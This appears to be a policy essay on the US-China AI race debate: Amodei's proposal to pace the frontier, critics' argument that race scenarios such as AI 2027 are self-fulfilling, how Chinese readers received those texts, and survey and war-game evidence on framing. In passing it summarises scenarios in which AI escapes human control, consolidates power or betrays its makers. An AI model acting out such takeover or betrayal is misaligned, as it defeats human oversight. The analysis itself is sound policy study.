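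In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to who was proposing the plan. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, preparing to go public, and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. If every American company slowed down together, Anthropic would stay in front. Amodei (2026) replied that November in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

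Anthropic also took some steps alone. It adopted a trial rule that a new model must wait 14 days before it helps to build the next one, and it delayed one large training run by six weeks. These steps set Anthropic back, but only slightly. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project estimated that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the delayed training run would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

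### Bauschard's objection

The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, Stefan Bauschard argued in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the essay's two aims conflict. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about education and AI, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he points out that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control and then, when he turns to China, treats AI as an obedient weapon. Bauschard asks why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. He also fears that an overwhelming American lead would make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. China might then move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI before the lead became permanent.

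The charge of contradiction is only partly fair. Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control they could dominate democracies militarily, so he has covered both possibilities for Chinese AI. The difficulty is with American AI, because his rule ends the slowdown when the lead runs out, whether or not anyone has learned to control the systems by then. If the safety work takes four months and the lead is six months, his aims are compatible. If the work takes 18 months, American companies must either let China pass them or go ahead with AI they do not understand, and under his rule they would go ahead.

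The best reply is Avi Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), which argues that the lead of a few months matters less than America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at about 9 to 1. A leading American laboratory has around 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese one. Research does not speed up in proportion, but Parrack thinks the American laboratory's research would still be about 1.9 times faster when the two have equally good models. So an American laboratory whose lead had run out could match its rival's research with about 29% of its computing power (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

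With nine times China's computing power, America could also put far more AI to work. If China used half its computing power for research and one American laboratory matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much left over as China ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). Parrack adds that going slower may do little harm anyway, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months.

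If Parrack is right, America can lose its lead and keep slowing down without falling behind, and Amodei's limit is stricter than necessary. Parrack considers three ways this could fail. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies stayed separate, as happens in AI 2027. The export controls might stop working, or America might accidentally lose its lead and fall behind China. His reply therefore depends partly on the chip controls that Anthropic urged in May. It also does less to address Bauschard's fear of a closing window, because Beijing might find 17 times as many AI workers, some of them in the armed forces, as alarming as a better model. Ding had raised the related problem that tighter chip controls make cooperation harder, especially if a future agreement relies on chips that report how their owners are using them.

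The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei has the order wrong. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, far longer than any American lead, so it probably requires an agreement with China. He wants America to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would have America resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing, while working to slow China down. In his November essay, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and wanted America to pursue coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls".

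## Do race scenarios help create the race? Critics, replies and Chinese readers

Amodei and his critics argue about how America should respond to China. An older complaint is that Americans who write about an AI race help to start one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2017) examined the dangers of race rhetoric four months after China published its AI plan, and looked for ways to describe the technology that would encourage cooperation. By June 2026 the complaint had well-known backers, including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and a former Japanese foreign minister, who both contributed to *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School. The anthology warned that the race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts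 see AI arms race as damaging*.

### From a text to a race

Applied to *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, this is a causal claim with four steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

| Step | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| 1. A text says China will race to AGI, and American officials believe it | An official who names the text and says it changed their view of China |
| 2. American policy changes as a result | A policy that Washington would probably not have adopted otherwise |
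| 3. Beijing sees the policy and takes it for a bid to reach AGI first | Chinese speeches, plans or military writings that interpret the policy this way |
| 4. China races, and would not have done so otherwise | New money, secrecy or pooled computing power that follows the policy and has no better explanation |

The fourth step is the hardest to show because both governments might start racing in response to the same improvements in technology, which would look as though one had provoked the other.

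The evidence for these two texts is thin even at the first two steps. No official has publicly credited *Situational Awareness* with a change of policy, and Congress did not fund the Manhattan Project for AGI that its commission proposed. The US government also hasn't acted much like one racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has even let Nvidia ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

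If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have about a 6% chance of happening. That is low, but it matters if the race could end in extinction. Most critics are also talking about American writing on a race as a whole, which is much more likely to have influenced policy than any single essay.

### "Against Aschenbrenner"

"Against Aschenbrenner", a post from July 2024, applied the objection to *Situational Awareness* in detail. It relies on the theory of securitisation, which holds that no danger is automatically a security matter. If pollution from a coal power station near the border killed ten people a year in the country next door, nobody would expect that country to bomb the power station, but it might well bomb the launch site of a missile that killed five. The smaller danger gets the military response because people with authority describe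 it as a threat to the nation's survival and their audience agrees.

The post then discusses Nathan Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis, which examined ten cases of possible threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. In such cases, some people try to secure humanity, which requires restraint by every country, while others try to secure their own nation, usually by getting ahead of its rivals. Sears found that the great powers tended to fail when the focus on national security won. After the Second World War, for example, plans for international control of atomic energy failed because each side feared falling behind.

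By the post's count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" describe the race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone. Word counts are a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner writes at length about how hard superintelligence would be to control, but they fairly reflect who he was trying to persuade.

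The post's argument about the healthy lead is more serious. Aschenbrenner needs a government that treats AI as a matter of national survival to get the lead, but he also needs that government to stop thinking that way at the most frightening moment so that it will use the lead for safety. The post argues that officials would be unlikely to make this switch, and cites the Manhattan Project, which continued after the German bomb project had failed. Patel had asked why defence officials would be any more careful than companies. "Against Aschenbrenner" adds that the campaign to win them over would make them less careful.

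The post argued that AGI might cost so much that only an alarmed government would pay for it, so without the alarm it would arrive much later. Companies have since paid for the data centres themselves, which weakens this argument.

The post's examples of success are also less encouraging than they look. Governments gave up no military advantage when they banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The post counts biological weapons as at least a partial success, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against them, so Aschenbrenner could have cited the same case.

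### Would China copy Washington?

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, worried that *Situational Awareness* might itself alert China to the importance of AI. Patel had raised this with Aschenbrenner, who admitted the trade-off was difficult and hoped that more Americans than Chinese would read him. Hanania thought they probably would, but that this would not help, because American officials might come to see AI mainly as a military technology and Chinese officials might then pick up the idea from them. He feared this more than Xi Jinping reading the essay.

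Hanania's reasoning depends on his view that Chinese officials often do what seems normal for people in their position, rather than calculate which policy would make China most powerful. They judge what is normal largely by watching their counterparts in other countries. His main example is genetics. China restricts genetic enhancement more than America does, and the scientist He Jiankui got three years in prison there for creating the first gene-edited babies, even though some American supporters of the technology used to warn that China would soon be breeding super-babies. Hanania thinks Beijing passed up the chance because no other government was treating genetics as a source of national power.

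He also lists ideas that China took from the West, including communism, market reform and the one-child policy. The last doesn't quite fit his theory, because Western alarm about population growth inspired the policy but no Western government had such a rule for Beijing to copy. If Chinese leaders can take a Western idea and act on it more drastically than anyone in the West, an essay might prompt them to act even if Washington ignored it.

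Hanania argued that Chinese interest in AI makes things worse whether or not alignment is easy, because America loses some of its lead if it is easy and can no longer solve the problem by slowing down alone if it is hard. He therefore wanted AI labs to tighten their security quietly, without a campaign about national survival. That would be difficult, because they probably need federal help to keep out Chinese spies, and Beijing would notice if Congress paid for that help or if the labs began screening their Chinese staff.

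He was more hopeful than most people about an agreement with China to slow AI research. A government that becomes alarmed because the United States is alarmed might also follow its example if it shows restraint.

### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2017 paper, later made a stronger claim in a chapter called "The Most Dangerous Fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

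Amadori and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying it is plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he calls the account of China's present behaviour a fiction, and he fears that it could become true if people act on it.

Transformer reached the same conclusion in May 2026, but its article is not independent support because it is based largely on a paper that the article's author and Transformer's editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI is better support, because he reached that view through his own research on Chinese industry.

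### Three replies

A claim can be true even if the Americans promoting it have something to gain. Technology companies would benefit from the race story whether or not China was racing. Readers of "Against Aschenbrenner" argued about this. One, who accepted much of Aschenbrenner's analysis, thought he had written Situational Awareness "to meme a narrative into existence". Another replied that Aschenbrenner's claims were nearly all empirical, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why.

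Aschenbrenner expected China to start treating AI as urgent when AI systems began to automate programming, so China's lack of urgency in 2024 does not refute his forecast. By late 2026 AI was doing much of the programming at the leading companies, so the country's behaviour now is a fairer test of that forecast.

A second reply is that some Chinese companies openly want AGI, and Americans did not invent that ambition. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want it. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

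But the Chinese companies have much less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

They may not all mean the same thing by AGI, either. The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less momentous. Several prominent Chinese scientists think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. One of them, Zhu Songchun, runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI and doubts that larger language models will be enough. A country where this view prevailed might spend money on robots rather than on the enormous training runs that both scenarios describe.

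Supporters of preparation can also argue that it is wise even if nobody knows what China will do. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that advocates of racing usually claim China would race whatever America did, in which case American preparations could not provoke a Chinese race. If that claim is uncertain, whether a measure is wise depends on how much it helps and how much it raises the chance of a race. For example, a measure that halves the damage from a Chinese race is worth taking unless it more than doubles the chance of one.

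If a crash programme would halve the damage from China racing, it does net harm only when it more than doubles the chance that China races. Someone who already puts that chance at 60% can ignore the objection, because 60% cannot double. For someone who puts it at 10%, a programme that raised it to 30% would increase the expected damage from 10% to 15% of the full amount. Better laboratory security would pass the test at either estimate, because it is much less provocative. The objection that race scenarios are self-fulfilling is therefore least persuasive to readers who already expected a race, as many security readers did.

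### China's AGI effort in late 2026

People can now check *AI 2027*'s forecast that China would commit itself to AGI by mid-2026.

| | *AI 2027*, for mid-2026 | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official aim | A national push for AGI | Using AI across the economy; "explore" paths to AGI |
| Companies | Begin pooling research under DeepCent | Remain separate |
| China's share of AI computing power | 12% | About 10% |
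| New chips | More than 80% go to one site | Spread over several sites and owners |

According to Transformer, the AI+ plan, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, as the Internet+ plan of 2015 did for the internet, and most urgently to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, the country's main planning document, does mention AGI. Published in March 2026, it says that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The phrase is cautious and commits Beijing to no particular method, but a future leader who wanted a bigger effort could build on it.

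Neither text can have prompted Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest. Workers started clearing the land in October 2023, eight months before Aschenbrenner published. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and its cost at $6.4 billion.

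Horinger's capacity roughly quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. That would still be only about 12% of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another, larger site in Inner Mongolia that has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s and may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The two sites together have about a tenth of that. China's computing power is scattered among competing companies, which is poorly suited to a national race to AGI.

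Beijing does coordinate some data centre construction. In May 2026, the same month that Transformer reported no concerted move to centralise computing power, Trivium China (2026) described Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's tour of data centres in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia. He was inspecting progress on the National Unified Computing Power Network, a state-led push to build a self-sufficient grid of data centres. The grid could serve factories and hospitals, as the AI+ plan intends. It is also worth watching because it might make it easier for the state to pool computing power later.

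*AI 2027* was therefore nearly right about how much computing power China would have but wrong, so far, about what its leaders would do with it. The leaders could still change course or could already be hiding a project, although a data centre big enough to matter would be hard to hide from satellites. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found that China did not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, but might feel compelled to try if the race story took hold.

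This evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of China, but it also gives some reason to doubt that race scenarios create races. More than two years after *Situational Awareness* appeared, China had not visibly begun the race that such writing was supposed to provoke. The effect may be slow, or Chinese leaders may pay more attention to US government actions than to American writing.

The chip controls suggest the latter. Chinese participants at the 2026 World AI Conference complained mainly about export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Their most common request was for Washington to take companies off the lists, and several said tariffs now worried them less. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage,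 possibly even in the Taiwan Strait. This is good evidence that American fears about AI can provoke China. But the controls began in 2022, before either text was published, and China has responded mainly by building up its own chip industry.

### What Chinese readers saw

Many Chinese people have also read the texts themselves. In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Duff (2026), a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western essays, including *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*. He found more than 20 pieces about *AI 2027* and 13 about *Situational Awareness*, some of which came in a second wave about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well. He estimates that coverage of *AI 2027* probably reached over a million readers, and coverage of *Situational Awareness* hundreds of thousands.

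The tone was mostly serious, and 85% of the sources took no position for or against the essay they described. Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays. Among sources on *AI 2027*, 60% mentioned it, usually briefly. Within a day of the scenario's release, AI Era, a technology account with millions of followers, published a summary that the finance site Sina Finance and The Paper, a state media outlet, also carried. The summary's timeline included Agent-5 consolidating its power by December 2027 but omitted everything about China, including the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese spies.

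Other versions left out different parts. Someone posted 46 minutes of Patel's three-hour interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander on the video site Bilibili, without the parts about the race with China and about misalignment. One blogger kept the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal of its makers, but called China by the slang name "East Big" and omitted the slowdown ending. A writer on Tencent News reported the scenario's forecast that China would wake up to AGI in mid-2026, and joked that it had woken up ahead of schedule.

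Duff thinks individual writers and editors made most of these cuts, partly to avoid trouble and partly because their audience cares more about technology than geopolitics. The government probably did not order the cuts, since both texts remained freely available in China and some writers discussed the sensitive parts openly.

As a result, many Chinese readers saw a different version of *AI 2027* from the one people argued about in Washington. AI Era's summary kept Agent-5's rise to power but left out the contest between the US and China, whereas American security readers tended to focus on that contest and pass over the loss of control. Someone who knew the scenario only from the summary would find a warning about AI and very little reason to race America.

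The original *AI 2027* often annoyed people who read it. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site where threads about it drew nearly 200,000 views, many commenters objected to China's role as the villain. Some dismissed the scenario as half science fiction and suspected that its writers were trying to influence American policy. A few said that Beijing should take a harder line with the United States. Hanania had feared this reaction, though it came from anonymous commenters with no say in policy.

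Duff is more hopeful about the effect on policy. He cites research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, which found that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates about AI and feed ideas from them into regulation. Concern about losing control of AI could reach Chinese officials this way, even if it came from an essay hostile to their government. The idea that America means to dominate the world with superintelligence could also reach them, if anyone chose to pass it on.

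The Chinese government has its own worries about controlling AI. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", which one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* took as a possible sign of concern that AI systems might behave unpredictably. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal seemed to define human control broadly, as preserving people's judgement and power in the age of AI. Western writers on AI safety tend to focus on superintelligence and extinction. These concerns overlap, but the overlap does not show that anyone around Xi had read Kokotajlo.

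It is harder to say whether Chinese officials treat either text as evidence of American intentions. Duff sampled media coverage, which would not reveal what officials or military analysts write for each other. The only state-affiliated interest he found in either text was The Paper's article on *AI 2027*. China's commerce ministry has used an American essay in this way, citing Amodei's plan for a slowdown as proof that the United States wants technological hegemony. But Amodei runs a leading AI company, which makes his views better evidence of American intentions than Aschenbrenner's or Kokotajlo's.

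Official American documents carry even more weight. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this opening made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One unnamed person's remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that race talk could do harm even without starting a race, by weakening the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to support an agreement.

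## What war games and survey experiments show about framing

A framing effect occurs when people with the same facts choose differently because of how the facts are presented. To measure one, researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different version of a message, and compare their answers. Random assignment spreads prior beliefs about China roughly evenly across the groups, so those beliefs are unlikely to explain a difference between them.

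A survey experiment tested messages about a US-China AI arms race, but it was run in 2018 and on the general public. War games about AGI have involved officials, but their organisers did not vary the story at random. No published experiment seems to have tested *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, or tried different race messages on security professionals.

### The 2018 experiment

GovAI (2019), a research centre then at Oxford University, used a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults. All of them read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which both countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for weapons, surveillance and propaganda. A quarter of them read nothing else. The others also read one of three messages:

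- **Pro-race:** America should invest much more to stay ahead. A leaked memo by a senior security official warned of "China's 21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **War risk:** The two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, with catastrophic accidents. Elon Musk warned of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** This message repeated the warning about accidents but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who feared a disaster for civilisation but thought that well-managed AI could do good.

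Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

| Message | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
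| Pro-race | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Each group had about 500 people, so a gap in agreement of up to six percentage points could easily be chance, and none of the gaps was larger. The clearest change was in the share of people who disagreed with investing more, which rose from 14% to 20% after the war-risk message.

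GovAI's own summary, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, says that the war-risk message reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. This appears to be a relative fall in an average score. The researchers scored answers from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. In the published tables, the average fell from about 0.61 to 0.45, which is 27% lower but a small change on a scale that spans four points.

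Even that small effect is doubtful. The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about accidents, yet it left support for military investment almost unchanged. Musk's talk of world war may have been more frightening than Hawking's mixture of danger and hope. The result may also be due to chance. The experiment compared each of three messages with no message on two policies, for a total of six comparisons. If no message had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of at least one statistically significant result.

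The pro-race message is the most relevant to the complaint that writing about a race makes people want one. It used an official's authority and the Manhattan Project comparison, but did not increase support for military AI. Similarly, in a survey experiment about American policy in Africa, presenting the policy as a way to counter China did not make it more popular.

But all four groups in the AI experiment, including the one given no extra message, had just read an opening paragraph saying that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding another argument to that claim. If the opening paragraph had already made all four groups more hawkish, comparing them would not reveal it.

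People who supported one policy were hardly less likely to support the other, with a correlation of only −0.05 between their answers. Someone who finishes a scenario wanting more military AI may also want talks with China, so an experiment that makes readers choose between the two would exaggerate how much they disagree.

It is unclear how far this applies to security readers. An official who has worked on China for twenty years is probably harder to persuade with a paragraph than an ordinary voter. But *AI 2027* is a long, vivid story, which may persuade people when a paragraph would not. The experiment also concerned military AI in general and took place four years before ChatGPT, when few respondents would have thought much about superintelligence.

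### What later polls add

Polls since then have asked the public about the contest in different ways. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans say it is extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. When Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) made voters choose, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

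These answers are compatible, since a voter can care about leading and care about safety more. A politician could still find public support for either policy by choosing which question to quote. But the polls had different samples as well as different questions, so comparing them cannot show how much the wording mattered.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that people more familiar with AI attached more importance to American leadership, even after controlling for sex, education and age. Learning about AI may make people want America to win, but it is just as possible that people keen on American technology take more interest in AI to begin with. It would take an experiment to separate these two explanations.

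The United States leads in both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, but Pew Research Center found that Americans were three times as likely to call China more advanced as to say the same of their own country, with many unsure. Someone who thinks China is already ahead could read either text as a plea to catch up, and would see little sense in using a lead to work on safety.

### Games about a race

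War games come closer to the situation in the two texts, because players have to make decisions while a rival makes its own. One of the older ones is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise in which players act for the American and Chinese governments and for AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In October 2024 its organisers drew lessons from 43 games held over four years. International agreements and the difficulty of making them last were recurring themes. The lessons came from the facilitators' experience, and most of the games took place before Aschenbrenner published Situational Awareness. They help identify how a race might go wrong, but they do not show how players would have behaved if the contest had been described differently.

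The exercises behind *AI 2027* have continued since it came out, and the AI Futures Project now counts more than 30. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staffers and journalists. Most games end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games but not others. Cyberattacks occur in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have ended in a third world war.

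The AI Futures Project does not say how many games ended each way, how often the two governments reached a deal, or how staffers' choices compared with those of AI researchers. The games helped the team write its scenario, but outsiders cannot use them to work out how often players choose to race.

Starting the game just after China steals an American model also makes some choices much more likely than others. The AI Futures Project begins there because it considers April 2027 the last point in its story that is close to a robust prediction. That is a sensible reason, but players who begin by learning that China stole the model will probably be less willing to trust China later in the game.

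One participant's account of two variants suggests how much the set-up can matter. In one game, the American government was competent, very worried about AI and led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the competent and worried government, while the American side behaved as the players expected it to in real life, and the AIs won easily. The participant pointed out that China had much less leverage. Two games prove very little, but in both the organisers had set one government's attitude to the danger before the players made any decisions.

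### RAND's exercise with officials

RAND's exercises are the best evidence about how people with government experience respond to an AGI crisis. In the exercise that Predd and colleagues describe in most detail, players spend two hours as the president's senior national security advisers. A cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones and robots across America and killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls.

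RAND ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. Current and former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The officials came from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and some had been deputy secretaries.

What the players wanted to do about China depended on whom they blamed:

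| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably with China in it |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

The players thought these responses were incompatible, because America could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes security officials would cooperate with Beijing against an AI that nobody controlled. It also fits the argument over *AI 2027*, in which a reader who doubts that Agent-4 is misaligned is left with a story about China.

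However, the game is evidence of how players respond to different information more than to different framing. An attack by China and an attack by a rogue AI are different events, and a competent adviser should respond to them differently. A test of framing would keep the culprit the same and change only how the briefing described it. Predd and colleagues also do not say how many players favoured each response, so their report cannot show whether officials were more hawkish than analysts.

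The players found some measures worth taking whoever was to blame, including strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. An official could support these without deciding whether China or AI was the greater danger.

### Why the games cannot settle the question

A player's decision in a war game may reflect the role more than the player's own judgement. RAND asked participants to represent the interests and responsibilities of their assigned office, though it did not bind them to any real person's views. Someone playing the defence secretary may call for a military response because that seems to be the defence secretary's job. The problem is worse when an American plays China, because the player acts out an American idea of how Beijing behaves. If that player makes China cheat, the other players learn to distrust China from a fellow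 player's assumptions about it.

Facilitators also influence the result by deciding how much of a lead America has, what the intelligence reports contain and which options the players' staff present. RAND made small changes to its scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion. This was reasonable for its purpose, but it makes the four runs harder to compare.

The players are not typical officials, either. RAND invited people whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, people who had shown an interest in the subject, and people recommended by its experts and other invitees. People who think AGI is unrealistic are less likely to spend an afternoon on a game about it.

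Finally, players in the same room influence each other, so 50 players in four games provide much less evidence than 50 separate interviews. Statisticians allow for this with a simple correction:

effective number of people = players / (1 + (players per game − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than chance) to 1 (identical). RAND's games averaged 12.5 players. If *r* were 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, its 50 players would provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

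Predd and colleagues wanted to find out what information, capabilities and plans the government would need in a crisis. A discussion among experienced people is a good way to do that, so none of this is a failure by the organisers.

### A test that would answer it

A better test would give security professionals a short scenario to read alone, with the same basic plot for everyone. An American company leads, a rival steals its best model, and a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be misaligned. Researchers would vary three features at random:

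| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | China | An invented country with the same chips, spies and lead to make up |
| Treaty | Inspectors could probably catch cheating | Inspectors would probably miss it |
| Ending | The AI kills everyone | America wins and keeps control |

This makes eight versions (2 × 2 × 2). A ninth group would read nothing about a race, which would fill the gap left by GovAI. Afterwards, everyone would divide 100 points among building faster, holding the rival back, and slowing down or negotiating. They would also rate how seriously they took the forecast, so that readers who dismissed it could say so.

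Changing the ending is the cleanest test of framing, because both versions would contain the same evidence about the AI up to the vote, and an invented ending is not evidence of what a real AI would do. If the extinction ending made readers much less keen to build faster, that would be an effect of the story's presentation. A difference between the two treaty versions would be harder to interpret, because learning that inspections work gives readers a good reason to prefer a treaty.

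Replacing China with an otherwise identical invented country would show how much readers' choices depend on what they already think of China. If they chose to race China but to negotiate with the invented country, their beliefs about China would have to explain the difference, since nothing else in the plot had changed. The researchers should also ask participants about China and about the risk of losing control of AI, preferably some weeks earlier so that the questions did not affect how they read the story. They could then see whether the ending swayed only people who were undecided to begin with.

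Survey researchers already use similar methods to study AI policy. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a proposal at once, to study preferences about AI regulation in seven countries. It found that people who saw AI as a high risk supported regulation more, while political ideology made no difference.

The main obstacle is finding enough security professionals. If about half of them would put most of their points on building faster, a study would need about 190 people, not counting the ninth group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two endings, and about 770 to detect a 10-point difference. It would need about 3,000 to detect whether the ending had a 10-point larger effect on people who trust China than on people who don't. Officials filled 17 places in RAND's four games. Military colleges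 and congressional offices might supply a few hundred volunteers, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

Randomising whole games would be harder still, because each game counts roughly as one observation. If the AI Futures Project had opened 15 of its games with a Chinese theft and 15 without one, it could have reliably detected only a very large effect, such as the two governments reaching a deal in three-quarters of the games in one set and a quarter in the other.
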